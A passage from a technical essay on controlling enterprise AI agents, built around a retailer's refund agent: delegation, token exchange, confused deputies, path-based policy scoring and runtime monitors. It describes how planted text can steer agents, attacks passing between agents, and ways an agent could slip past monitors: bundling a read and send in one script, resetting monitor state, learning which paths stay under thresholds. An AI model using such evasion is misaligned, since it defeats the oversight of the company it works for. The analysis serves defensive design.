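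Restricting answers to a fixed form limits a leak but doesn't eliminate it. Ten yes-or-no answers can identify any number between 1 and 1,024, so an agent allowed to ask ten questions about a fraud score in that range can reconstruct it. The retailer would have to limit the questions as well as the answers. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore treat even a short answer as a release of data that the company has to authorize.

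Free text needs a different kind of declassification, and several systems use a language model for part of it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives a separate model only the protected records and the proposed output, and asks it whether the two are unrelated. The paper reports very low leakage, which it attributes partly to how narrow the question is. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each labelled piece of text influenced the output, then passes the estimate to a declassifier, which can also be a language model. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model may point to evidence that a message is safe to send, but the system holds the message until the message meets every release condition, and the model's explanation can't replace any of them. This seems safer, since a persuasive but mistaken explanation doesn't release anything by itself.

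### Where a fixed rule is enough

The argument for a check before execution is stronger for data exposure than for retrieval, because the email's text and recipient are known together only when the agent proposes to send it, and nobody can undo the exposure once the wrong person has read it. Exposure inside the company is sometimes easier to reverse. For example, the retailer can delete a note from shared memory if no later session has used it.

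As with retrieval and API calls, the rule can be an existing one. To enforce "do not send content to anyone who is not allowed to read its sources", the harness needs only the labels and the list of recipients. Deciding whether to make an exception requires new judgment.

Some agents, such as one that prepares sales reports for the retailer's managers, never have to contact anyone outside the company. The retailer can withhold their email tools and block their internet access, including web searches, so nobody has to judge individual messages to outsiders. These restrictions wouldn't stop an agent from revealing one colleague's information to another, and the *CI-Work* results suggest that agents overshare most in internal messages.

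The support agent has to write to customers, so a complete block would stop its work, but a template would remove most of the risk. The email could read "We have refunded €180 to the card ending 4402". The harness would fill in the amount and the digits from the payment record, and the agent would decide only whether to send the email, so the fraud score could not appear in the text. The request to the vendor could also be a form with the order value, the age of the account and the number of recent refunds.

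Templates work as long as the other agent asks nothing unexpected. If the vendor's agent asks why the customer has bought three coffee machines since March, the template has no field for the answer, and the support agent again has to decide what to reveal.

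## Delegation between agents

The vendor's fraud agent chooses its own steps, so it can ask a question that no template covers. When the support agent delegates the fraud check, it gives up some control over how the work is done and who else takes part.

### The decisions inside one delegation

A support agent makes several decisions when it hands a fraud check to another agent, even though a log may record the check as a single tool call.

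| Decision | A cautious choice | A loose choice |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to delegate | Ask only about unusual claims | Ask about every claim |
| To whom | The vendor under contract | Whichever agent a search turns up |
| Which task | "Count the refunds on this card since January" | "Deal with this claim" |
| Which information | The order value and the age of the account | The whole conversation |
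| Which permissions | None | Access to the order system |
| For how long | One minute | Until someone cancels it |
| Whether the delegate may delegate again | No | Yes, to anyone |
| How far to trust the answer | One factor among several | A final verdict |

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a conceptual paper from Google DeepMind, argues that some tasks are too small to delegate because the overhead of negotiating the terms and verifying the result would exceed the task's value. For other tasks, it proposes that an agent delegate only if someone can verify the outcome, and otherwise split the task until each part is verifiable.

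The fraud check doesn't fit that rule well. If the retailer pays a dishonest customer, it may never find out, so it has little to compare the vendor's verdict with. The retailer could instead ask the vendor's agent how many refunds other shops have paid to the same card, with a reference for each, and apply its own threshold. The vendor's agent would then also have much less to decide.

### Choosing a delegate

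Many companies will choose the delegate themselves when they sign a contract. An agent that has to find a delegate in a public marketplace must rely mostly on descriptions.

In *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) tested how well such descriptions predict performance. They collected 9,759 agents from public platforms, including OpenAI's GPT store, and wrote 2,952 concrete tasks. They ran about 20 likely candidates on each task, totaling 66,740 runs. A language model scored every result from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as success. On a sample of 500 runs, its judgments matched human annotators' judgments about 97% of the time.

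The researchers then had search programs pick agents based on the agents' documentation. With the best program, only 37.5% of the top five results were agents that had succeeded at the task. For broader goals, which a user might state without specific inputs, the best figure was 23.1%.

Those percentages probably overstate the problem. A program that found a good agent outside the 20 candidates would presumably get no credit, because nobody had run that agent on the task. Three of the search methods also helped select the candidates, which gives them an advantage over the others.

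A second experiment avoids most of this difficulty by asking programs to rank 20 agents with known results by quality. A perfect ranking scores 100. For concrete tasks, a random ranking scored 51 and the best program scored 65. For broad goals, the scores were 48 and 65. Reading the descriptions therefore improved the ranking, but by less than a third of the difference between a random ranking and a perfect one.

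A few improvised test questions don't seem to be enough for choosing an agent. Wu and colleagues put such questions to candidate agents and used the answers to adjust the ranking. They describe the improvement as substantial, but on 100 broad goals the score for the top five rose by at most 1.6%, and the ranking by GPT-5.2 got 2.7% worse. A retailer that knows how 500 old refund claims turned out could test the vendor's agent much better by running it on all of them before signing.

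The benchmark also measures only how well an agent completes a task, so an agent that scores highly at spotting fraud may still keep every address it receives.

### A deputy with two sources of authority

A trustworthy delegate can still do harm if it uses its own permissions to carry out someone else's request. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy calls the account "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

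1. Tymshare's customers used a shared compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file in which the compiler would write debugging information.
2. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in its own directory.
3. Tymshare kept its billing file in the same directory.
4. A customer gave the name of the billing file as the place for the debugging information.
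5. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write there and allowed it. The billing data was lost.

The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. According to Hardy, the compiler worked with authority from two sources and could not indicate which one it was using for a particular request. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy concluded that a program should instead receive a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the billing file and would not have had one.

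The vendor's fraud agent could become a confused deputy in the same way. It serves many retailers and can read all their claims. Suppose a planted sentence in a delivery note leads the support agent to ask the fraud agent for the names and addresses of similar claimants. The retailer has no right to other retailers' customer records, but the vendor's database will return them if it checks only the fraud agent's credential, because that agent is allowed to read them.

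The support agent also has two sources of authority. It should read the order with the customer's authority and issue the refund with the retailer's, because customers have no right to issue refunds. Using the retailer's authority for both leads to the problem described under retrieval, where other customers' records leak.

### Exchanging tokens for the fraud check

Programs usually prove their authority with a token, a piece of data that another program can verify. OAuth is the common standard for letting one service use another on a person's behalf, as when a calendar service reads someone's flight bookings. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends OAuth to let a program trade one token for another with different contents.

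Suppose the vendor's agent needs to look up how many refunds the customer has received, and the retailer is willing to let it query the order system.

1. The customer logs in. The retailer's authorization server, the program that issues tokens, creates one for her session.
2. The support agent sends the server two tokens. The subject token identifies the customer, on whose behalf the request is made, and the actor token identifies the agent. The request also names the vendor as the audience, the service meant to accept the new token, and asks for a smaller scope, the list of permitted operations.
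3. The server validates both tokens, applies the retailer's policy and issues a new token. The support agent attaches it to its request to the vendor.
4. The vendor's agent sends that token back to the server along with its own actor token, and receives one that works with the order system.
5. The order system checks the last token and returns the number of refunds.

At step 4, the server has to check whether the vendor's agent may act for this customer. The token from step 3 can include a `may_act` field that identifies the agent permitted to do so.

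| Token | On whose behalf | Who acts | Where it works | Scope | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Customer | – | Support service | Orders, purchase history, profile | 1 hour |
| Request to the vendor | Customer | Support agent | Vendor's agent | Refund history | 5 minutes |
| Lookup | Customer | Vendor's agent | Order system | Number of refunds this year | 1 minute |

The lifetimes are illustrative. If *P₀* is the set of operations the session token permits, and *P₁* and *P₂* are the sets for the next two tokens, the retailer wants

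P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀

so that no agent passes on more than it received.

The standard makes requesting a smaller scope optional, and the authorization server decides what to issue. Canceling the session token doesn't generally cancel tokens derived from it, so a token for the vendor could outlast the customer's session. Short token lifetimes limit that risk.

The support agent could skip the exchange and forward the customer's session token to the vendor's agent. If the order system accepted the token, the vendor's agent could read all her purchases and her profile for up to an hour, and the order system would log the requests as hers. Jones and colleagues call it impersonation when the receiving system can't distinguish the actor from the person represented. A token that names only the customer can still have a narrow scope, so a company has to decide both what the token permits and whom it names.

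For a routine fraud check, the retailer can avoid the procedure by looking up the number itself and including it in the request, so the vendor's agent needs no credential for the order system. Token exchange is useful when the vendor's agent has to look up things the support agent couldn't predict.

### What A2A and MCP leave to the company

Version 1.0 of the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, its first stable version, came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. It added signatures to the cards that describe agents. A signature helps a company verify who published a card and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the description is accurate.

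A month before that release, Tomašev and colleagues listed what A2A lacked for risky delegation. A caller would accept a task marked "completed" without further verification. The protocol had no standard place to attach proof that the delegate had done the work, and no structured way to agree beforehand on scope, cost and liability. Signed cards don't fill any of these gaps.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and a developer can put another agent behind the same interface. Tomašev and colleagues credit MCP with making calls easy to log, because every request and result takes the same form. But they found that it gave callers full use of a tool, with no built-in way to limit them to reading certain records, for example. They also found that it had no support for long delegation chains.

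Wide adoption doesn't close these gaps. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organizations support A2A and that it is integrated into the platforms of Google, Microsoft and AWS. These figures come from the project itself and don't show how many companies use A2A to delegate sensitive work. A retailer that adopts both protocols still has to decide which customer details to send, which permissions to attach and whether to believe the answer.

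### Where the proposals disagree

Under most proposals for agent identity, a token should name both the person and the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), from the OpenID Foundation, recommends such tokens because services often can't detect when an agent is impersonating its user.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using three tokens. One identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limits. The user signs the third, a delegation token that refers to the other two and specifies the scope and expiry. A service could then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, and check whom the agent represents and what that person has allowed.

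Specifications differ on how much of a delegation chain the receiving system should examine. Token exchange can record the whole chain by nesting one agent's identity inside another's, so the lookup token in the example would name the vendor's agent and, inside that entry, the support agent. But Jones and colleagues require the receiving system to ignore earlier agents when it decides on access. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, requires validation of the entire chain and forbids any delegator from granting more access than it has.

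The existing standard would not allow the order system to refuse a request on the grounds that an unapproved agent had handled it two steps earlier. The authorization server would have to detect that agent's involvement when it issued the token. This is workable if the retailer's own server issues every token in the chain, but harder when each company runs its own server, because the retailer then depends on the other companies' checks.

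Companies also record the delegation chain in different ways. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a project at NIST, the US standards agency, and industry guidelines both identify the lack of a standard format for these chains as an obstacle to enterprise adoption. McGuinness (2026) proposes a common structure in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes internet standards. The structure would have separate fields for the registered software, the person who gave permission and the agent now using that permission. The draft is an individual's submission and expires on 1 November 2026, so it isn't yet a settled standard for companies to build on.

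The proposals also differ on who should vouch for an agent's identity. South and colleagues mainly use a central identity provider, because existing software can already renew and revoke its tokens. They acknowledge that credentials an agent can present directly may reveal less personal data, and they favor combining the two. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) relies on decentralized identifiers. The agent's human owner issues the agent a credential for a fixed period, which the framework can revoke early. This could help agents from companies that have never dealt with each other, but a retailer with one fraud vendor under contract has little need for it.

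Deciding what the limits should cover is harder. South and colleagues want structured rules about resources, such as files and databases, because ordinary software can enforce them even when the model misbehaves. A language model may draft the rules from a plain-language instruction, and a person then approves them. Such a rule can restrict the vendor's agent to the refund count, but it can't ensure that the vendor uses the count only for this claim.

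Tomašev and colleagues would also make permissions depend on an agent's reputation. If its score dropped suddenly, the system would cancel its active tokens along the chain. Each agent could add further restrictions to a token before passing it on, much as Hardy's capabilities combine a resource with the right to use it. The token design seems practical because it builds on existing types of token. The reputation score is more doubtful, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could inflate it by accepting only easy tasks.

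### Lost instructions and passed-on attacks

The wording of a task can change as agents pass it along, even when the token they use is narrow. The support agent summarizes what the customer wrote, the vendor's agent may summarize it again for another agent, and either of them can drop a condition. Suppose the customer explains that she bought three coffee machines because she runs a café. If the first summary leaves out the café, the purchases look suspicious to everyone who handles the task later.

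If each handoff between agents preserves a given detail with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* handoffs preserve it with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per handoff, the chance of losing the detail is 5% after one handoff and about 19% after four. The 95% is only an illustration, and real losses may not be independent, but long delegation chains need very reliable handoffs.

Tomašev and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the "zone of indifference", a term from organizational studies for the range of instructions people follow without thinking about them. They argue that for current models, this zone includes almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. A slightly wrong request can therefore pass through several agents, each of which complies. An attacker can also split a harmful task into parts that look harmless to the agents that receive them.

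One proposal is for agents to question ambiguous requests or refer them to a person. But people who get too many referrals may start approving them by habit, as Anthropic's permission-prompt test suggests.

The multi-CaMeL experiments described earlier showed that attacks can also pass from one agent to another through a handoff, even when each agent has its own protection. This matters most when a later agent has greater permissions than the one the attacker reached.

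Agents are likely to leak information to each other simply by oversharing, as they did with simulated human colleagues in *CI-Work*. The rates measured there may not carry over to communication between agents, but an agent writing to another internal agent faces a similar choice about what to leave out.

The delegate's reply also needs checking, because a malicious delegate could return subtly false data or include instructions aimed at the model that reviews its work. The harness can block such instructions by accepting only a number from 0 to 100 from the fraud agent, but this doesn't ensure that the number is correct.

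### Whether a list of permitted pairs is enough

A company could try to avoid these problems with a fixed list of which agents may contact which others. For example, the list might allow the support agent to contact only the fraud vendor and the agent that schedules collections, and the harness would block its requests to any others. Such a list is easy to enforce and prevents the agent from delegating to an unlisted agent because a web page recommended it. The company only has to list the few pairs it allows out of the *n*(*n* − 1) possible among *n* agents, which is 20 for five agents and 2,450 for 50.

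The list restricts who may receive a request, but not what the request contains. The support agent could send the vendor two numbers or the customer's entire conversation, and the list would allow either.

Permitted pairs of agents can also combine into a route that nobody approved. Suppose the support agent may ask the retailer's analytics agent for help, and the analytics agent may consult an advertising company's agent. A customer's complaint can then reach the advertising company in two permitted steps, although the support agent may not contact it directly. Tomašev and colleagues propose rules on which permissions an agent may grant to others. Such rules would let the retailer forbid the second step for customer data, but the retailer can enforce them only inside its own systems. It can't see which agents the vendor's agent consults, so it has to rely on its contract with the vendor.

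Fixed rules could also include a standard form for the request and a standard scope for the token. For the routine fraud check, that would settle nearly everything months ahead. As with retrieval and API calls, earlier approval can cover many later facts, provided a program applies it to each request. The rules can't settle free text in advance, such as the answer to an unexpected question about three coffee machines, because its content doesn't exist until the agent writes it.

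Later review is too late for only part of a delegation. When a retailer asks a vendor's agent for a fraud score, it can later revoke a token or ignore a score it hasn't yet acted on, but it can't take back information the agent has already read. The retailer therefore has to check outgoing information before the handoff, but can wait until just before the payment to check the reply.

### Who answers for a delegate's error

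Suppose the vendor's agent consults a data supplier's agent, which confuses the customer with someone of the same name. The vendor reports probable fraud, and the retailer refuses the €180. The customer complains to the retailer because it is the only company in the chain she has dealt with.

Tomašev and colleagues would assign liability along the chain of contracts. A retailer would hold its vendor responsible, and the vendor would seek compensation from its supplier. No agent could excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor. Each agent would verify the work of the agent it hired and pass a signed record of that check back up the chain.

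They concede that responsibility can disappear in a long delegation chain, where the person who made the original request can't reasonably audit every agent. They therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person for new authority. The retailer could sensibly place one wherever the vendor asks to involve another company.

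An agent can't pay compensation, so someone else has to be liable for its actions. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that this is why trust in human operators doesn't transfer directly to agents. An employee who wrongly approves a refund can lose their job. When an agent makes the same mistake, the consequences fall on the people and organizations around it. The paper recommends first limiting the agent's authority, then asking how much of that authority the agent can use without review.

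Tomašev and colleagues propose that delegates put down a deposit that they lose if they fail. In practice, a company would have to fund the deposit. This may make the company more careful about what it deploys, but it wouldn't give the model a reason to choose better at the next step.

Another answer is to name a person responsible for each agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* distinguishes delegation, which gives an agent a temporary right to act, from ownership, which ties the agent to a responsible human. Ownership gives an investigator someone to contact. But Tomašev and colleagues warn against placing people in a delegation chain merely to absorb blame for outcomes they can't control. A manager who has 30 seconds to approve a refund based on a vendor's score is close to that position.

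Even after the companies agree on liability, they have to establish which agent made the mistake. Tokens can show who acted for whom and with what permission, but not whether the information was correct. If the support agent sent the wrong refund count, the vendor's score may have been reasonable given the data its agent received. To check, the retailer needs the exact request and reply, along with whatever the vendor's agent got from its supplier. The vendor may not want to reveal its suppliers, so the retailer has to secure access to those records in the contract.

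## Violations that arise only from a sequence of decisions

An agent can stay within its permissions at every step and still cause a breach, because some steps are harmful only in combination. Suppose the retailer has another agent that prepares sales reports. It is allowed to read next season's confidential prices and to email suppliers. If it reads the prices and then emails a supplier, the email may reveal them, even though the permission checks on the database and the email tool both pass.

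Kaptein and colleagues give an example with two agents. Banks use information barriers to separate staff who advise companies on confidential deals from staff who trade shares. Suppose a bank's advisory agent reads about a pending takeover and then asks the trading agent for a market summary. The reply may contain trading information related to the deal, which the advisory agent would then hold alongside the deal data. The request could also tip off the trading side about which company to watch. Both leaks can happen even if each agent opens only files it has permission to open.

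A company could try to prevent this by never giving one agent both permissions. The agent that reads confidential prices would have no email tool, and the agent that writes to suppliers couldn't open the database. But if one agent can delegate to the other, a single request combines the two permissions again. The separation also doesn't suit the support agent, which has to read an order and write to the customer for every refund.

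### Scoring a step by what came before it

As explained earlier, Kaptein and colleagues' policy function scores a proposed step using the agent's path and a record shared across the company. Their example policy against data exfiltration (the unauthorized transfer of data out of a company) is

π = σ_max / σ_ceiling if the step sends data outside, and 0 otherwise

Here σ_max is the highest sensitivity of anything the agent has accessed during the task, and σ_ceiling is the top of the scale. Suppose the retailer uses a scale from 0 to 4 and rates its refund policy 0, a customer's order 2 and the vendor's fraud score 3. It also counts the payments system as internal.

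| Proposed step | Highest sensitivity so far | Sends data outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the policy library | 0 | No | 0 |
| Look up the order | 0 | No | 0 |
| Ask the vendor's agent for a fraud check | 2 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Pay €180 | 3 | No | 0 |
| Email the customer | 3 | Yes | 0.75 |

The same email would score 0 if the agent had read only the refund policy. To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues use

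v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j)

which is the probability that the step violates at least one policy, provided the violations are independent. Suppose another policy discourages long tasks with a score that rises to 1 at 40 steps. The agent has taken four steps before the email, so this policy returns 0.1. The combined score is 1 − (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.775.

The company then sets thresholds for letting a step pass, blocking it, or "steering" the agent. To steer, the harness can pause the task and ask a person for approval, alert someone, or add a hint to the agent's context. An approval becomes part of the path, so later scores can fall. The score for a policy that forbids outside messages without approval would drop from 1 to 0. The score for the exfiltration policy would not drop, because a manager's approval leaves σ_max at 3. The retailer would have to write approval into that policy too for its score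 to fall.

At company level, the framework asks for as much useful work as possible within a risk budget *B*:

maximize E[Σ u] subject to E[Σ v_T] ≤ B

*u* is the value of a task and *v_T* is the score of its last step. Without *u*, a company could meet any budget by blocking everything. With a budget of 0.1 and 50 refunds in progress, the average final score could be at most 0.002.

Counting only the score at the last step can miss earlier violations. If the support agent emails the customer and then closes the ticket, the exfiltration policy returns 0 at the end, whatever the email contained, because closing the ticket is an internal step. A company that adopted the budget would do better to count the highest score on each path.

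### How small scores add up

Twenty policies that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, and a hundred that each return 0.01 produce 0.63. Kaptein and colleagues expect companies to have tens to low hundreds of policies, so the harness could stop a step even when every policy returns a low score for it. They claim in one place that the combined score does not grow artificially with the number of policies, but later list that growth as an open problem. The later passage is right, since every policy that returns more than 0 raises the total.

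The 0.64 figure may also be far too high. If all twenty policies depend on the same fact, such as whether an email address is unfamiliar, their violations are not independent, and the chance that the step violates at least one of them could be as low as 0.05.

The scores also need to be calibrated, so that about 75% of steps scored 0.75 turn out to be violations. The example policy fails this test. If 0.75 were the true probability, the retailer's 2,000 daily refund emails would produce 1,500 breaches a day, but an email that states only the refund breaches nothing. Calibrating the scores would require many recorded paths that people have labeled as violations or not, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has enough yet.

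These problems mostly disappear if each policy returns only 0 or 1. The combined score is then 1 if the step violates any policy and 0 otherwise, however many policies there are. Kaptein and colleagues expect most real policies to take this form. The retailer could let only these 0-or-1 policies block a step and use graduated scores for alerts. It could also run each new policy without enforcement for a while, as Kaptein and colleagues recommend, to see which legitimate refunds it would have blocked.

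### Remembering a path without rereading it

Some paths run to thousands of steps, and rereading one before every new step would be wasteful. The policy engine can instead keep a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity so far, whether a person has approved anything, and the number of steps taken. After each step it updates them:

σ_max ← max(σ_max, σ_step) and steps ← steps + 1

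The computation needed for an update doesn't grow with the length of the path. For all eight of the paper's example policies, these values give the same answer as the full record would.

The company has to choose in advance which values to record. If the retailer later decides to hold refunds when a customer's address changed earlier in the same task, it needs a new field, and tasks already in progress won't have it. A maximum also discards detail. A σ_max of 3 means the agent read something sensitive, but doesn't distinguish the fraud score, which the customer may not see, from her own medical reason for returning a product, which she may see. The data labels described earlier preserve that distinction.

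### Access rules that already depended on history

The common kind of access control can't detect a breach made up of permitted steps, as Kaptein and colleagues argue, because it ignores earlier steps. Some kinds that take earlier steps into account can detect such a breach.

Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), formalized a rule for analysts at financial firms, who may advise many companies but not competing ones. They sort files by company and put competing companies in the same conflict class. An analyst may open a file only if

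- he has already opened files about that company, or
- he has opened nothing about any company in its conflict class.

A new analyst may open any file. Once he opens one on Oil Company A, he can still open one on Bank A but not one on Oil Company B. If he had started with Oil Company B, the system would have blocked him from Oil Company A instead. The system therefore needs a table of who has opened what. Kaptein and colleagues' barrier policy works in much the same way. It returns 1 if the agent has accessed data on one side of a barrier and the proposed step involves the other.

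Brewer and Nash also showed why a list of current permissions isn't enough. If an analyst falls ill and a manager wants a colleague to take over her files, the manager can't tell whether the change would breach the wall, because the colleague's permissions don't show what he has already read.

Information can also cross a wall indirectly. Suppose one analyst has access to Oil Company A and Bank A, and another has access to Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's data into the bank's files, the second can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid an analyst to write to one company's files while he can read undisguised data about another. A message from an advisory agent to a trading agent could leak information in the same way.

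Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, points out that under that rule a user could write to only one object, and only early on. An agent that writes something in most of its steps would soon stall. Kessler proposes building additional walls as information moves.

Programmers later applied the idea to code. Acharya and Edjlali (1997), in *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code*, built a system for Java programs in which users could combine several policies and change them while a program ran. Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, proposed a simple rule for calculating a program's rights. Each piece of code *c* has a fixed set of rights *S(c)*. Whenever it runs, the program's current rights *R* shrink to those that *c* also has:

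R ← R ∩ S(c)

The reduction lasts after *c* finishes, unless trusted code explicitly restores the lost rights. Java and Microsoft's equivalent checked only calls still in progress, so a completed call to untrusted code did not affect the check, even if its result influenced what happened next.

The fraud check fits this pattern. The vendor's agent has no right to issue refunds, so the support agent would lose that right after reading the vendor's reply. A program could check that the reply is a number from 0 to 100 and then restore the right. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann describe history-based control as safe but liable to stop authorized code from running. Here, if a developer forgot to restore the right, the support agent could not issue any refund that involved a fraud check.

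### What changes when the reader is an agent

These older systems weaken the claim that sequences need a new kind of control, but they support the view that checks must happen at execution, because nobody can apply the Chinese Wall rule without knowing which file the analyst opened first.

Agents make the rule harder to apply in some ways. Because a model can paraphrase, a record of opened files doesn't show how much of their content ended up in an email. Prompt injection can also influence which files the agent opens.

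Agents also make it less obvious whose history the company should record. Brewer and Nash insisted on recording the human user's history, because someone could otherwise open two competitors' files through two different programs. An employee with five agents could do the same. The bank therefore has to combine the agents' histories under the person or team they serve, which is one use for the shared record in Kaptein and colleagues' framework. In the engine they describe, updates to that record can arrive late, so if two agents access opposite sides of a barrier at almost the same moment, both checks may pass.

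Agents make the wall between competing clients easier to maintain in one respect. An analyst can't forget what he has read, so a bank needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class, but it can start a new agent with an empty context for each client. The separation holds only if the agents share no memory and no single employee reads the output of agents working for competitors.

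### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a violation. One example is "no Send after FileRead". The monitor needs only two states for this rule, however long the program runs. It starts in a state that means "no file read" and moves to the other when the program reads a file. From then on, the monitor refuses every attempt to send.

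Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that can be broken only by an identifiable event after a finite number of steps. The monitor must be able to judge each run by itself, without knowing how the run will continue or what would have happened in other runs.

| Rule | Can the monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No outside email after reading the fraud score | Yes | The email would complete the violation, and the monitor can refuse it |
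| The retailer eventually pays every approved refund | No | Any unfinished run could still end in payment |
| The retailer pays every approved refund within 48 hours | No | The monitor can't stop the clock |
| Nobody outside can infer the fraud score from the agent's behavior | Not exactly | The answer depends on what the agent would have done with a different score |

Basin (2012) notes that a monitor can enforce history-based access rules, so in principle it can enforce the information barrier and the rule against emailing after a confidential read. For the last rule in the table, a monitor can only enforce a stricter substitute, such as blocking every outside message after the agent has seen the score.

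Even an enforceable rule works only if the monitor recognizes every relevant step. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and that the definition of "Send" has to include them all. For the support agent, these would include the email tool, a web search, a request to the vendor and any script with internet access. The agent must also be prevented from changing the monitor's stored state, or it could reset "file read" to "no file read".

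### Duties that follow a permitted step

Some company rules require a follow-up action. For example, the retailer might allow refunds above €150 with a manager's approval but require a report to the finance department within a day. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, a policy engine that can express such rules. It supports permissions, prohibitions, obligations, and dispensations that waive an obligation in particular cases.

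1. A program intercepts the proposed action and reduces it to three items: who is acting, what the action is and what it affects.
2. The engine permits or prohibits the action. If no rule applies or the engine fails, it refuses.
3. If the action goes ahead, the harness adds any resulting obligation to the result that the model reads. Another program records the deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it.

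The design uses the same engine for tool calls and messages to other agents, so the retailer could use one rule to prohibit disclosing card numbers in both a web search and a fraud check. Rules can also refer to categories. If the retailer bans access to "payment data" and later classifies gift-card numbers as payment data, the ban covers them without any change to the rule.

A company can specify which of two conflicting rules prevails. In one of the paper's examples, a payments agent may not make a high-value payment by itself, but approval from a named treasury authority overrides the ban. This avoids the problem described under API calls, where an €18,000 refund went out because "allow refunds" came first in a list.

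AgenticRei always issues the obligation, but the model still has to fulfil it. Schneider's result explains why a monitor that can only stop steps can't guarantee that the model will do so. The deadline can pass while the agent does nothing. Where a report requires no judgment, the retailer could have an ordinary program send it. Joshi and colleagues are working on automating more of this enforcement.

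The evidence for AgenticRei is thin. Joshi and colleagues report preliminary timings of under 10 milliseconds per decision on one machine, but no tests of how many violations it stops or how much legitimate work it blocks. The prototype only compares a credential's issuer with a list of trusted issuers and doesn't verify a cryptographic signature. It also checks actions one at a time, so a rule against emailing after a confidential read would work only if another program supplied a record of the read.

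### What AgentSpec stopped in tests

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One example rule applies before a money transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the model reconsider.

| Agent | Without AgentSpec | With handwritten rules |
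|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, 750 risky instructions | Tried to run code 422 times | Rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs |
| Robot, ten kinds of hazardous task | Carried out 0% to 79%, depending on the kind | Carried out none |
| Robot, safe tasks | Completed 58.6% | Completed 54.3% |
| Self-driving system, eight scenarios chosen for traffic violations | Broke the rules | Complied in all eight |

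The 333 flagged programs are 79% of the total. The paper's claim of over 90% presumably leaves out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw, which raises the share to 91%. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. They had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the same test set, which probably improved the results.

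The language model o1 wrote less reliable rules. They stopped 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some were too narrow, protecting only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned the robot from pouring anything, even water onto a houseplant. A newer model would probably write better rules, but both mistakes are easy to make when the written requirement is vague.

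These results provide little evidence about violations spread over a long sequence of actions. In AgentSpec's formal definition, a condition can refer to everything the agent has done, but a check on a proposed action needs only the current state and that action. In one test, the robot fills a mug, finds a laptop and is about to pour when the rule checks what the water would land on. That check doesn't depend on the robot's earlier actions. For such a check to work on the retailer's reporting agent, the current state would have to include that the agent had read the confidential prices.

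### Where a record of the path falls short

The path framework remains untested, and two of the three people who proposed it list an affiliation with Kyvvu, a company that develops a policy engine of this kind. Kaptein and colleagues write that agents call Kyvvu's engine before each step. By the paper's definition, this enforces a rule only if the agent cannot skip the call.

An agent that writes code can also perform several actions in one recorded step. A script might read the customer database and send the contents to a website while the path records only "run script", so a monitor that looks for a read followed by a send finds neither. AgentSpec partly addresses this by examining the script's text. One of its rules looks for a program that fetches a page from an unlisted site and prints what it finds. A check on the text might miss a script that assembles an address as it runs. Wang and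 colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running the script in a sandbox that exposes each operation to the policy engine as a separate step, but nobody has yet settled how to connect the sandbox to the engine.

Gradual changes in an agent's decisions can pass every check. Suppose the support agent slowly accepts weaker evidence of damage, and the share of claims it approves rises from 80% to 95% over three months. Each refund is still below the limit and goes to the right card. The retailer could notice the trend by comparing many paths, but it would need a reliable baseline and a threshold for acceptable change. A real increase in broken machines could also produce the same trend.

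Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents don't plan around the checks. They consider this reasonable for the agents of early 2026 but call it fragile, since an agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores could learn which paths stay below the threshold. An attacker could also do this planning, using planted text to direct the agent through a series of low-scoring steps. One possible defense is to simulate what the agent might do next before permitting the current step, but this would probably require a language model, so the decision might vary between runs.

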